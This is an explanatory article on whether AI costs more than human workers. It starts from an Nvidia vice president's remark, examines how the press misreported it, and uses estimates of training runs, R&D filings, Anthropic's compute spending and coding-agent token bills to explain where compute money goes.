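# Why AI can cost more than human workers: the Nvidia executive's remark and the costs behind it

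## What the Nvidia executive said and how it was reported

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, told the news site Axios that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. Other outlets repeated the remark over the following weeks, often as evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) now costs more than human labor. They did not distinguish between a team spending more on AI than on pay and AI costing more than a person for the same work.

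A company can spend more on AI than on workers even when AI costs less per task, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an insurer pays ten clerks $1 million a year to process claims and spends another $2 million on an AI system that handles as many claims as forty clerks would. The AI bill is twice the payroll, but each claim costs half as much to process with AI as with a clerk. If the insurer instead spent $100,000 on a system that did half of one clerk's work, the AI bill would be a tenth of the payroll, but each claim would cost twice as much with AI.

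Compute means the processing done on AI chips, and also the cost of buying, renting and powering them. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), Nvidia's main product. AI developers use compute for training, which builds or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to produce answers. Most businesses pay only for inference, either through a subscription or by the number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) that the model reads and writes. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. It reads and writes tokens at every step, so one job for an agent can use far more tokens than one question to a chatbot.

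### The remark in Axios

The remark appeared on 26 April 2026 in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now*, a short article about companies that now spend more on AI than on salaries. Catanzaro said that for his team, "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios quoted only that sentence from him, with no figures and no explanation of what the compute was for. It is unclear whether he was counting only salaries or also stock, benefits and employer taxes.

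Axios cited two other cases alongside his. Uber's chief technology officer had already used up his AI budget for 2026. Amos Bar-Joseph, chief executive of the startup Swan AI, had boasted on LinkedIn about his bill from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The bill was $113,000 for one month for a team of four, according to 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees*. That is about $28,000 per person. Axios suggested from these cases that human labor might prove more cost-efficient "after all". The cases do not support this suggestion, because none of them includes what the same work would have cost if people had done it.

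### Who Catanzaro is and what his team does

Catanzaro is Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research. He took his doctorate at Berkeley and worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, and his group at Nvidia applies AI to language, computer graphics and chip design, according to the company's own profile, NVIDIA's *Bryan Catanzaro*. A conference biography, HumanX's *Bryan Catanzaro*, lists the products he helped create:

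- cuDNN, which the biography describes as Nvidia's first AI product;
- DLSS, which uses neural networks to produce graphics with less computation;
- Megatron, software for training large language models.

Megatron, also known as Megatron-LM, splits the training of one very large model across many GPUs.

His main project now is Nemotron, a family of language models that anyone may download and modify. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reported the latest launch on 3 December. Catanzaro estimated in a January 2026 interview with Interconnects, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, that about 500 people at Nvidia work on Nemotron nearly full-time. He leads the effort with two other vice presidents. "My team" in the Axios quotation could therefore mean his own research group or something closer to the whole project,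 and the two would have very different payrolls.

The work is mostly training models and running experiments on them, which takes more calculation than any number of extra employees could do by hand. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest model in its generation, on 25 trillion tokens of text. Catanzaro told Interconnects that the team runs "a lot of expensive experiments" to decide things like how to blend its training data.

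The best evidence of what Catanzaro had in mind is an interview that Fortune published 17 days before the Axios article. In *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), he said at the HumanX conference in San Francisco that his researchers' main complaint was that "they want higher limits" and more GPUs, and that much of his job now consisted of finding compute for them. He also said that his team "uses AI very deeply in our work". The compute in the later quotation may well include both the training and testing of Nvidia's models and the AI tools that researchers use while they build them. How the cost divides between these is unknown. Since Catanzaro said his staff wanted more compute than he could get, he was probably not complaining that people would have been cheaper.

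### From one team to workers in general

On 28 April, two days after Axios, Fortune published a longer article based on the quotation. Rogelberg (2026), in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees*, took Catanzaro's sentence from Axios and did not draw on Goldman's interview. The second half of the headline attributed to the Nvidia executive the claim that "right now AI is more expensive than paying human workers", leaving out the words "for my team". The body of the article included those words, but used the sentence to support a broader claim that AI is costing technology companies more than the people they employ.

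The reasoning in the rest of the article is not Catanzaro's, though readers could easily take it for his. Rogelberg got the explanation of why AI costs more from Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance at the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence, who pointed to AI providers' hardware and energy costs and spoke of a "short-term mismatch". Lee was describing companies that buy AI as a service and weigh it against labor, whereas Catanzaro's team builds models at Nvidia, which designs the chips. Rogelberg also wrote that a 2024 MIT study "backs up Catanzaro's experience", but the study was about when automating visual tasks is worth the cost, and a research group's budget has no bearing on that question.

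Fortune republished the article on 14 June with changes. The new version, Rogelberg (2026), in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee*, ends with a note that an earlier one ran in April. The web address under which Rogelberg first published now opens the June text, so anyone who follows an April link will find material that did not exist in April. These are the main differences, along with some phrases that stayed the same:

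| | 28 April version | 14 June version |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of the quotation in the headline | "employees" | "employee" |
| What the MIT study "backs up" | Catanzaro's experience | "these executives' experiences" |
| Technology layoffs in 2026 so far | More than 92,000, at nearly 100 companies | More than 118,000, at nearly 100 companies |
| Uber | Its technology chief has overrun his budget | Adds that the year's budget for AI coding tools was gone by April, after Uber ranked employees on leaderboards |
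| Microsoft | Offers buyouts to staff | Adds that it is cancelling most of its direct licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent |
| When Uber's technology chief spoke | "earlier this month" | "earlier this month" |
| When the research firm Gartner issued a forecast of AI costs | "last month" | "last month" |

The June version did update some dates, changing when Catanzaro spoke to Axios from "recently" to "in April". But it left the date of the Uber technology chief's April remark unchanged, so a reader would conclude that the remark was made in June and might take it as evidence that the problem was continuing. The layoff count rose by 26,000 while the number of companies stayed at "nearly 100", which also appears not to have been updated. Catanzaro's sentence is the same in the body of both versions, and the June article adds other examples but no further information about the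 remark.

Other outlets departed further from the original remark. *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees* (Shibu, 2026), published by Entrepreneur a day after Fortune's first version, rewrote Fortune's article. It kept "for his team" in the summary, but opened by attributing to Catanzaro the view that AI is not reducing labor costs. Wccftech's headline, *NVIDIA’s Own AI Costs Now Exceed What It Pays Human Employees*, applied one team's costs to the whole company. TechRadar's *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees* turned the remark into a claim that technology is still the more costly option. Telecomlive's *Nvidia VP Bryan Catanzaro has a message for every company cutting jobs* departed furthest, reporting that he warned employers that layoffs will not save them money. Axios quoted no such warning, and Telecomlive offered only the Axios sentence as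 support.

The technology commentator Om Malik was among the writers who objected at the time. In om.co's *With AI, Headline isn’t the story* (2026), he listed outlets that had picked up the quotation, including Tom's Hardware, TechSpot and Futurism. Malik called the remark true but specific to teams that build advanced models, which naturally spend more on compute than on pay. He said most companies use AI for customer support or marketing and have very different bills. His claim about model builders is well supported. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute cost more than salaries and all other spending combined at the three AI developers for which it had data. His claim about other companies is probably right for most of them, though he gave no figures, and Swan AI shows that a small firm can run up a very large bill without training a frontier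 model.

### Total cost or cost for the same work

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already far beyond* pointed out that Catanzaro did not specify whether compute costs more in total or more for an average worker's amount of work, and guessed that he meant the total. That reading is much more likely, because of what the team does and because Catanzaro compared two of its costs without mentioning output. The headline nonetheless referred to "AI workers", which suggests that Nvidia had compared the cost of a machine with that of a person. Catanzaro does not appear to have publicly clarified the remark since.

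When does it make sense to compare the price of AI with the price of a person at all? Marek Kowal, in *Substitution, Augmentation, Activation*, answers by separating three uses of AI:

- Substitution: AI does work that a person used to do. Kowal's examples include routine translation and simple customer queries.
- Augmentation: AI helps a person do work that the person still does, as when a radiologist uses it to read scans.
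- Activation: AI does work that nobody was ever going to hire people for, such as checking billions of transactions for fraud as they happen.

Kowal thinks only substitution allows a direct price comparison. With augmentation, he says, buyers should compare one tool with another, and with activation they should compare the cost with the value of the result. He classes Catanzaro's case as activation and says Axios and Fortune both misread their sources. He gives the example of a water utility, which spends more on infrastructure than on plumbers, but that doesn't mean plumbers would deliver water more cheaply than pipes.

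The distinction fits the three cases in Axios well. Catanzaro's compute goes largely into training and experiments, which is activation. Uber's engineers use AI tools to write software, which is augmentation. Swan AI comes closest to substitution, since Bar-Joseph presents his spending as a way to grow without adding staff. His is the only case where AI spending should be compared with the cost of a person, but information is missing on how many people he would otherwise have hired and whether the AI does their work well enough. Kowal stresses the quality of the work, arguing that when companies have regretted replacing people with AI, the reason has more often been poor work than high cost.

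These categories can overlap in real budgets. Catanzaro's researchers use AI in their own work as well as building it, so part of their compute is probably augmentation. Kowal also goes too far in treating augmentation purely as a choice between tools, because a manager with $200,000 can often either buy more tokens for the current engineers or hire another engineer. The cost of hiring matters to that choice even though the AI replaces nobody. The manager also needs to know how much extra work each option would produce, which can't be determined from the size of the existing AI bill.

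The size of the bill arguably still matters. Axios argued that even the companies with the largest technology budgets will have to prove a return on AI spending, particularly if they answer to shareholders every quarter. That argument applies whether or not people could have done the work. Once a company spends more on compute than on staff, compute is the larger expense to justify, and a rise in its price adds more to costs than an equal percentage rise in pay. Kowal would accept much of this, since he also wants companies to weigh cost against value.

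Catanzaro has to make that defense inside Nvidia. He told Interconnects that Nemotron is "actually a business decision" because Nvidia has to understand how models work to know which chips to design. He said its customers can tell it only a limited amount, because they keep what they learn from costly experiments to themselves. Nvidia could also sell the chips his team uses for more than $30,000 each. He told Goldman that when he asks for more of them, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sometimes answers that "those are sold".

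## Why an AI research team can spend more on computing than on pay

The chips that Catanzaro asks Huang for do more than train the final version of a model. Researchers first train many test models to try out ideas, and they run existing models to write training text. After the final training run, they use more compute to teach the model particular skills and test it. An estimate for the final run alone therefore leaves out much of what a research team spends.

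Axios did not report what Catanzaro was counting, so it is an inference that he was talking mainly about this kind of compute.

### Where the compute goes

Much of the work is trial runs. Researchers usually can't work out in advance which mix of training text or which model setup will work best, so they train test models and compare them. Catanzaro told Interconnects that Nemotron has about twenty areas of work, each with a leader who works out which experiments would prove or disprove the ideas staff submit on an internal website. The team also runs what he calls integration studies, which combine as many as a hundred ideas in one model to see whether it beats the previous one. Failed ideas use compute too, and Catanzaro said researchers seldom talk about the failures that come before a published result. The experiments in Nvidia's papers are therefore probably a small part of those it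 paid for.

Nvidia describes some of these trials in its technical report on the largest Nemotron 3 model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). To test whether a collection of legal texts was worth adding, the team trained a partly trained copy of the smaller Nano model on another 100 billion tokens. Its average accuracy on more than 100 legal tasks rose from 64.6% to 74.7%. Other trials measured how much quality Nvidia lost by training Ultra in NVFP4, a compact number format that is faster but less precise. At three points during training, the team switched a copy of the model to a more precise format and trained it on 74 billion more tokens, solely for comparison. The gap in training error between the copies and the NVFP4 model averaged less than 0.4%.

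Some of the training text is synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. For Ultra, Nvidia used a model from the Chinese Qwen family to write 5.4 million summaries of legal cases, and other models to write questions and answers on science, mathematics and general knowledge. Filtered and synthetic web text made up nearly half of the tokens in the first three-quarters of Ultra's main training. Running a model to write synthetic text is inference, but it is a research cost here because no customer pays for the output.

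The main training run produces a model that can continue a piece of text but is not yet good at following instructions or using tools. Developers address this partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Each attempt requires inference, and a long software task can take many steps. Nvidia also trained more than ten "teacher" models for Ultra, each for a particular domain. Ultra then generated its own answers while the teachers guided its choice of each token.

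Testing continues throughout training. Nvidia saved a copy of Ultra every 25 billion tokens, or about 800 copies over the main run. It averaged groups of these copies in different ways, tested many of the resulting models, and chose one that did well at knowledge, mathematics and code.

Poor coordination can multiply all of these costs. Catanzaro told Interconnects that groups within Nvidia used to build overlapping models and datasets separately, and that this required "k times the GPUs, where k is the number of independent efforts". Over roughly the year and a half before the interview, the groups combined their work under the Nemotron name. Five groups that each train their own model need about five times the compute of one joint project, so combining them could sharply cut a company's compute bill while its payroll stays the same.

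### What one training run costs

Researchers estimate the calculation in a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. Nano has 31.6 billion parameters, of which about 3.2 billion are active.

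Nvidia trained Nano on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), so the main run took about 6 × 3.2 billion × 25 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ operations. An Nvidia H100, a GPU that went on sale in 2022, can realistically complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, the run would take 1.2 billion seconds of GPU time, or about 333,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, the usual unit for pricing compute.

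At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $1 million, and at $6 it would cost twice as much. Prices vary with the type of chip, the length of the contract and how scarce capacity is.

Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its main run therefore took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly fourteen times as many as Nano's, and would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. Those assumptions probably overstate the GPU-hours, since newer chips complete more operations a second in the compact format that Nvidia used, though they also cost more per hour. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes an earlier Nvidia run of similar size, which trained a model with 56 billion parameters, all active, on 20 trillion tokens.

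The same formula gives a price for trial runs. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) compares ways of training in the compact format, using models with the same designs as Nano and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H. The researchers trained each test model on up to a trillion tokens and stopped some runs early.

| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
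| Trial of legal texts on Nano | 3.2 billion | 100 billion | 1,300 | $4,000 |
| Test model with Nano's design | 3.2 billion | 1 trillion | 13,000 | $40,000 |
| One precision check on Ultra | 55 billion | 74 billion | 17,000 | $51,000 |
| Test model with Nemotron-H's design | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 33,000 | $100,000 |
| Nano, main run | 3.2 billion | 25 trillion | 333,000 | $1 million |
| Nemotron-H, main run of the largest model | 56 billion | 20 trillion | 4.7 million | $14 million |
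| Ultra, main run | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 4.6 million | $14 million |

These figures cover only the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. They exclude synthetic data, reinforcement learning, the teacher models and testing.

### How much compute it takes to match a payroll

If we also assume that each of the roughly 500 people on Nemotron costs Nvidia $400,000 a year in salary, stock, benefits and employer taxes, the team costs $200 million a year. Nano's main run would then cost about 0.5% of that amount, and Ultra's about 7%. Final runs like these cost too little to make Catanzaro's remark true of his team. If it is true, most of the computing money must go to experiments and other work around the final runs, or to larger models.

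Experiments could easily cost as much as the team's payroll. At $40,000 each, ten test models a year per team member would match it. With the 8-billion-parameter design, four per person would be enough. Not everyone on a team of 500 trains models, so those who do would have to run more, but one or two a week is plausible for a busy researcher with enough chips.

One GPU running all year at $3 an hour costs $26,280, so about 15 of them cost as much as one employee at $400,000. A team of 500 would spend more on compute than on pay if it kept more than about 7,600 GPUs running all year. Nvidia used 6,144 GPUs for a single Nemotron-H run, training 768 copies of the model in parallel on 8 GPUs each. At $3 an hour each, those GPUs would cost about $18,000 an hour, or $161 million a year. Companies try to keep such chips busy, so when a final run ends after a month or so, researchers can use them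 for the next experiments.

For compute to cost "far beyond" pay, the team would need many more GPUs. Spending five times the payroll on compute would mean about 38,000 GPUs in constant use. The comparison also depends on the size of the team, which Catanzaro found hard to define. He told Interconnects that Nvidia had invited about 2,000 people to a Nemotron all-hands meeting, and that the true number was somewhere between 500 and 2,000. With 2,000 people, the payroll would be $800 million, and compute would match it only at about 30,000 GPUs.

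### Nvidia's research spending

Nvidia does not publish accounts for Catanzaro's team, but it does report research spending for the whole company. In the three months to 26 July 2026, it spent $7.054 billion on research and development, up from $4.291 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The company attributed the increase primarily to a 127% rise in compute infrastructure costs and a 30% rise in compensation and benefits, including stock. It did not give dollar amounts for either.

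It is possible to estimate the amounts by assuming that research had only these two costs. Call compute in the 2025 quarter C and pay in that quarter P, both in millions of dollars. Then:

C + P = 4,291

2.27C + 1.30P = 7,054

Multiplying the first equation by 1.30 gives 1.30C + 1.30P = 5,578. Subtracting this from the second leaves 0.97C = 1,476, so C is about 1,521 and P about 2,770. By the 2026 quarter, compute had grown to 2.27 × $1,521 million, or about $3.5 billion, and pay to 1.30 × $2,770 million, or about $3.6 billion. Because Nvidia rounds its percentages, these results could be off by up to about $50 million.

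Assuming there were only two costs is a much larger source of error. Nvidia also lists "engineering development costs" among its expenses, and designing chips involves prototypes, laboratory equipment and software licenses. The effect on the estimate depends on how fast these other costs grew. The table uses $500 million as an example of what they might have been in the 2025 quarter.

| Other research costs, 2025 quarter | Growth over the year | Compute, 2026 quarter | Pay, 2026 quarter |
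|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $500 million | None | $3.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $500 million | 30% | $3.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| $500 million | 100% | $2.6 billion | $3.4 billion |

Compute was higher than the simple estimate if other costs grew more slowly than pay, and lower if they grew faster. Pay was at least $1,551 million, the cost of researchers' stock alone. Nvidia therefore probably spent similar amounts on compute and pay across its research as a whole, but the filing doesn't show which was larger. A new accounting rule should help by requiring companies to disclose how much employee pay and depreciation each main category of expense contains. Nvidia will apply it from its annual report for fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028.

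But spending on compute is growing much faster than pay. For the six months to July 2026, Nvidia reported research spending of $13,375 million, up from $8,280 million a year earlier, with compute up 120% and pay again up 30%. The same method gives about $6.4 billion for compute and $7.0 billion for pay. Subtracting the second quarter leaves $2.9 billion for compute and $3.4 billion for pay in the first, so compute rose by about 18% between the two quarters and pay by about 6%.

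Compute may well have overtaken pay since then. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported total operating expenses of $9.2 billion, up from $8.4 billion. That total combines research with sales and administration, so the two equations don't apply to it. But if compute and pay grew at the same rates again, compute reached about $4.1 billion and pay about $3.8 billion. That would leave about $1.3 billion for sales and administration, close to the previous quarter's $1.4 billion.

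These averages include many people who design chips or write software for customers, the computing they need, and presumably the AI tools that Nvidia's engineers use. A group that mainly trains language models probably uses more compute per person than the company's researchers in general. If compute and pay cost about the same on average, compute quite plausibly costs far more than pay for Catanzaro's team.

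Nvidia's contracts with cloud companies are better evidence because they relate more directly to his work. As of July 2026, Nvidia had committed to spend $29 billion on cloud services for research on its open models and self-driving software. The open models it named were Nemotron; Cosmos, which simulates physical surroundings; and GR00T, which controls humanoid robots. Of the $29 billion, $8 billion falls due in fiscal year 2028, which begins in February 2027. At $400,000 a person, $8 billion would pay 20,000 people, ten times the number invited to the Nemotron meeting. Pay would come close to that amount only if a very large number of people worked on robots and self-driving cars.

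In November 2025, Nvidia reported $26.0 billion in multi-year cloud agreements, up from $12.6 billion a quarter earlier, according to a copy of its results commentary on Boardroom Alpha. Most of that money was not yet due when Catanzaro spoke in April 2026. Some of the capacity was for DGX Cloud, a service that Nvidia offers to customers, so not all of it was for research. Still, the doubling in three months suggests that the company was preparing for its researchers to use much more compute, which fits Catanzaro's account of staff who could not get enough.

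### What a chip costs the company that makes it

Most companies pay the market price for an AI chip, so the cost of using one is fairly clear. Nvidia can also use its own chips. Its gross margin for the July quarter was 75.0%, so making and delivering its products cost about a quarter of what customers paid. At that average margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 would cost Nvidia about $7,500 to make and deliver.

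Catanzaro's statement could be true or false depending on which of these amounts he had in mind. Suppose his team of 500 used 40,000 Nvidia-owned chips that each lasted four years. The chips would cost $300 million a year at the market price, well above the assumed payroll of $200 million, but $75 million a year based on what Nvidia spends to make them. Electricity, buildings and networks would add to both figures.

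Companies ordinarily record equipment they make for their own use at what it cost to make, so the lower figure is closer to what appears in Nvidia's accounts. The market price is a better guide to what Nvidia gives up when customers want more chips than it can supply, because it can't sell a chip that goes to a researcher. Nvidia said in its July filing that it had "certain supply constraints", and Huang regularly tells Catanzaro that chips are already sold, which shows that the company does have to choose between research and sales. If supply caught up with demand, another chip for research would cost Nvidia only what it took to make, so the same experiments would become much cheaper for the company even if customers' prices did not change.

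Nvidia probably rents much of its research compute. Depreciation and amortization, which spread the cost of equipment and other long-lived assets over several years, came to $2.1 billion for the whole company in the six months to July. Leases for data centers and offices cost another $0.4 billion. That leaves about $4 billion of the estimated $6.4 billion of compute. Some of it is electricity and other running costs, and the rest is most likely payments to cloud companies. Nvidia owes $3 billion under its cloud research contracts for the second half of the fiscal year, which is consistent with that.

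When Nvidia rents computing from cloud companies, it pays a market rate, so the low cost of making its chips matters less than its gross margin suggests. Some of the rent may, in a sense, have come from the cloud companies themselves, because Nvidia made a profit selling them chips. Counting that profit would reduce the cost to Nvidia as a whole, but a research leader's budget would probably show only the rental bill. Catanzaro has not explained how Nvidia charges his team for computing on rented hardware or on hardware Nvidia owns.

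### Compute and staff costs at AI developers

Companies whose main business is selling AI models also spend more on compute than on people. The most recent figures come from Anthropic, which filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with third-quarter results, on 2 November in order to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts compute and infrastructure spending at $9.9 billion for that quarter, against revenue of $17.0 billion.

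Sacra does not give a figure for staff costs, but its other figures imply an upper limit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. Of that, $7.7 billion went to things other than compute, such as pay, marketing and office space, and included about $2 billion for matching donations. Even if all the rest had gone to employees, staff would have cost $5.7 billion, and compute would still have cost 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI's figures for three developers show the same pattern.

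Anthropic is only partly comparable with Catanzaro's team because much of its compute serves paying customers, whereas research compute may not produce anything to sell for months, if ever. Serving more customers takes more inference but not necessarily many more researchers, so Anthropic could spend more on compute than on pay even if its researchers used few chips. Sacra's compute figure combines research with serving customers, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between compute and pay comes from research.

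The price of compute also has a large effect. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute spending in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, which implies that compute spending rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion in three months. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also connects that spending with the loss, which followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Growth slowed in the third quarter too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At a company in this position, compute spending can rise sharply relative to pay within a quarter, even if employees' work stays the same.

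Anthropic's compute bill will probably keep growing. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, according to Sacra, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. That averages $17.5 billion a quarter, about 75% more than the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic will owe most of this even if demand for its models doesn't grow as it expects.

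## How AI tool bills grow, and the companies that overspent

Most companies don't train models, so they pay for compute mainly through the AI tools their staff use. A 500-token question to a chatbot and an answer of the same length cost about 2 cents at the November 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work. An agent working on a piece of software can cost hundreds of times as much, mainly because the model has to reread the whole job at every step.

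### One agent session, step by step

AI providers charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which it reads. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output at five times the price of input.

A language model does not retain earlier requests. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a test, the agent's software sends the model the original instructions, everything that has happened so far and the new result. The model chooses the next action, and the software sends everything again with a little more at the end.

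Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, made up of the model's reply and whatever the tool returned. The model reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second and 218,000 at the hundredth. With n steps, S tokens at the start and a tokens added per step:

input tokens = n × S + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

For 100 steps, this gives 2 million + 9.9 million = 11.9 million tokens. At Claude Opus 5's input price of $5 per million, reading them costs about $60. Only 218,000 of those tokens are new, and the model has already read the other 98%.

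A session's cost grows faster than its length. A 200-step session reads 43.8 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as a 100-step session.

A budget based on a simpler example could be far too low. Anthropic's pricing example is an hour of coding on Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs about 70 cents. The agent above would pass 50,000 input tokens at its third step.

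### Discounts for text the model has read before

Providers reduce the cost of re-reading by caching text, which means storing it in a processed form so the model doesn't have to process it again. Anthropic usually charges a tenth of the input price to re-read cached text. In the 100-step session, the 11.7 million repeated tokens would then cost $5.84 and the new ones $1.09, for a total of about $7 instead of $60. Caching also raises the price of new text to 1.25 times the input price if it is stored for five minutes, or twice the input price if it is stored for an hour. The five-minute option adds 27 cents to the session.

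The discount disappears if the stored text expires. Suppose a developer leaves a session on Fable 5.2 just before its hundredth step and comes back after lunch. Storing the conversation again would cost about $2.18, while re-reading it from the cache would have cost about 4 cents. Changing some settings mid-session also restarts the cache. Two engineers can therefore give an agent the same job and run up quite different bills.

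### The same session at late-2026 prices

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens re-read from the cache. These prices date from 9 November 2026, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released its competing model, GPT-6.2 Astra, eight days later. It has the same input and output prices but charges $0.40 per million cached tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*.

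The example also assumes 1,000 output tokens per step. In *Two Meters*, the developer who blogs as paddo (2026) measured 990 on Fable 5 and 1,207 on Fable 5.1, so this assumption is reasonable. The table assumes that Anthropic still charges 1.25 times the input price to store new text.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads again | 11,682,000 | $2.34 | $4.67 |
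| New text, including storage | 218,000 | $2.18 | $2.18 |
| Output, including reasoning | 100,000 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Total with caching | | $8.52 | $10.85 |
| Total without caching | | $99.20 | $99.20 |

The two models' costs differ much more in long sessions. When a request to Astra contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and raises the output price by half. The example would reach that length at step 128. A session of 200 steps would cost about $42 on Astra and $21 on Fable 5.2, which has no such surcharge. Two separate sessions of 100 steps on Astra would cost about $22, so developers can save money by starting a new session for each part of a job that can be split.

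The developer Paddo priced each step in ten days of Paddo's own Claude Code transcripts at Anthropic's list rates. On Fable 5, re-reading cached text accounted for 67% of the cost, storing new text for about 20% and output for 12%. The 8,002 steps cost an average of 42 cents each, which means the model was re-reading about 280,000 tokens at a time. The example above averages only 119,000, so real sessions can involve considerably more re-reading. Re-reading cost $1 per million tokens on Fable 5, five times the rate on Fable 5.2.

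### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users pay for this reasoning as output, though they often see only a summary of it or nothing. Developers can usually choose how much a model reasons, but they can't always turn reasoning off. For example, OpenAI rejects requests to turn it off in Astra.

The effort setting can change the bill a lot. According to paddo, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through the same tests at maximum effort, and Fable 5.1 produced 140 million output tokens to Fable 5's 83 million. The average cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.69, even though Anthropic had just cut the price of re-reading by three-quarters. At the third-highest effort setting, Fable 5.1 matched Fable 5's best score for less than half of what it cost at maximum.

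Some of the extra output is duplicated work. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 warns that at high settings the model may draft much of a long document in its reasoning and then write it again as the answer. A 30,000-word report is about 40,000 tokens, so a full draft would add $1.60 at Fable 5.2's prices. Fable 5.1 was also more likely to rewrite a whole file when a small edit would do. In paddo's logs, 44% of its file operations were full rewrites, compared with 16% on Fable 5, though paddo cautioned that the sample was small and some of the work involved creating new files.

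### Large files, retries and teams of agents

One large file can greatly increase the cost of a session, because the agent rereads it at every later step. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper PDF contains about 125,000 tokens. If the agent opens one at step 10, rereading it in the 90 later steps adds 11.25 million tokens. That nearly doubles the tokens read in the session and adds about $3.50 on Fable 5.2, or $91 without caching.

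Retries raise the bill in a similar way. If an agent tries a fix that fails, the failed code and error messages stay in the conversation, and the model processes them again while it tries something else. If the developer gives up and starts over, the company pays for a second session. The bill doesn't show which tokens led to working code.

Companies can also run several agents at once. A lead agent splits the job among subagents, each with its own conversation. If one lead agent and eight subagents on Fable 5.2 each used as many tokens as the example, the job would cost about $77. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or more than a thousand. A thousand such sessions would cost about $8,500, and one person could start them with a single instruction.

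Switching to a cheaper model can cut the bill by less than the difference in input and output prices. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs a quarter as much as Fable 5.2 for input and output, but the same $0.20 for cached text. Eight Sonnet subagents would therefore cost $31 instead of $68, a saving of 54% rather than 75%. The saving would be smaller if the weaker model needed more steps.

Anthropic limits how much customers on a flat subscription can use in five hours and in a week, rather than charging them more for heavier use. Paddo quotes one subscriber who used up a five-hour allowance in 16 minutes with five subagents, and in 8 minutes with eight. A company that pays by the token has no such limit unless it sets one, so it may not notice a problem until it has spent the money.

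### Uber

This happened at Uber in early 2026. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already", mainly because engineers had taken up Claude Code so quickly. Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026) summarized the interview on 17 April. The Information and most later coverage said the budget was for all of Uber's AI spending that year, while two Fortune articles said it was for AI coding tools, which would make it smaller.

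About 5,000 engineers worked at Uber, and 95% of them used tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. The company had encouraged this with leaderboards that ranked staff by how much AI they used. The leaderboards may have got reluctant engineers to try the tools, but they also gave them a reason to waste tokens, because a failed session counts as much as a successful one in such a ranking, and a long session counts more than a short one.

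The best clue to Uber's spending comes from a trade publication article, Orosa's *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*, which says heavy users were spending $2,000 a month each. If all 5,000 engineers had spent that much, the bill would have been $40 million over four months, or $120 million over a year. The real figure was probably lower, since most of them were presumably not heavy users. Even $120 million would be only 3.5% of the $3.4 billion Uber spent on research and development in 2025. Uber had underestimated what AI would cost, but there is no sign that it spent more on AI than on its engineers.

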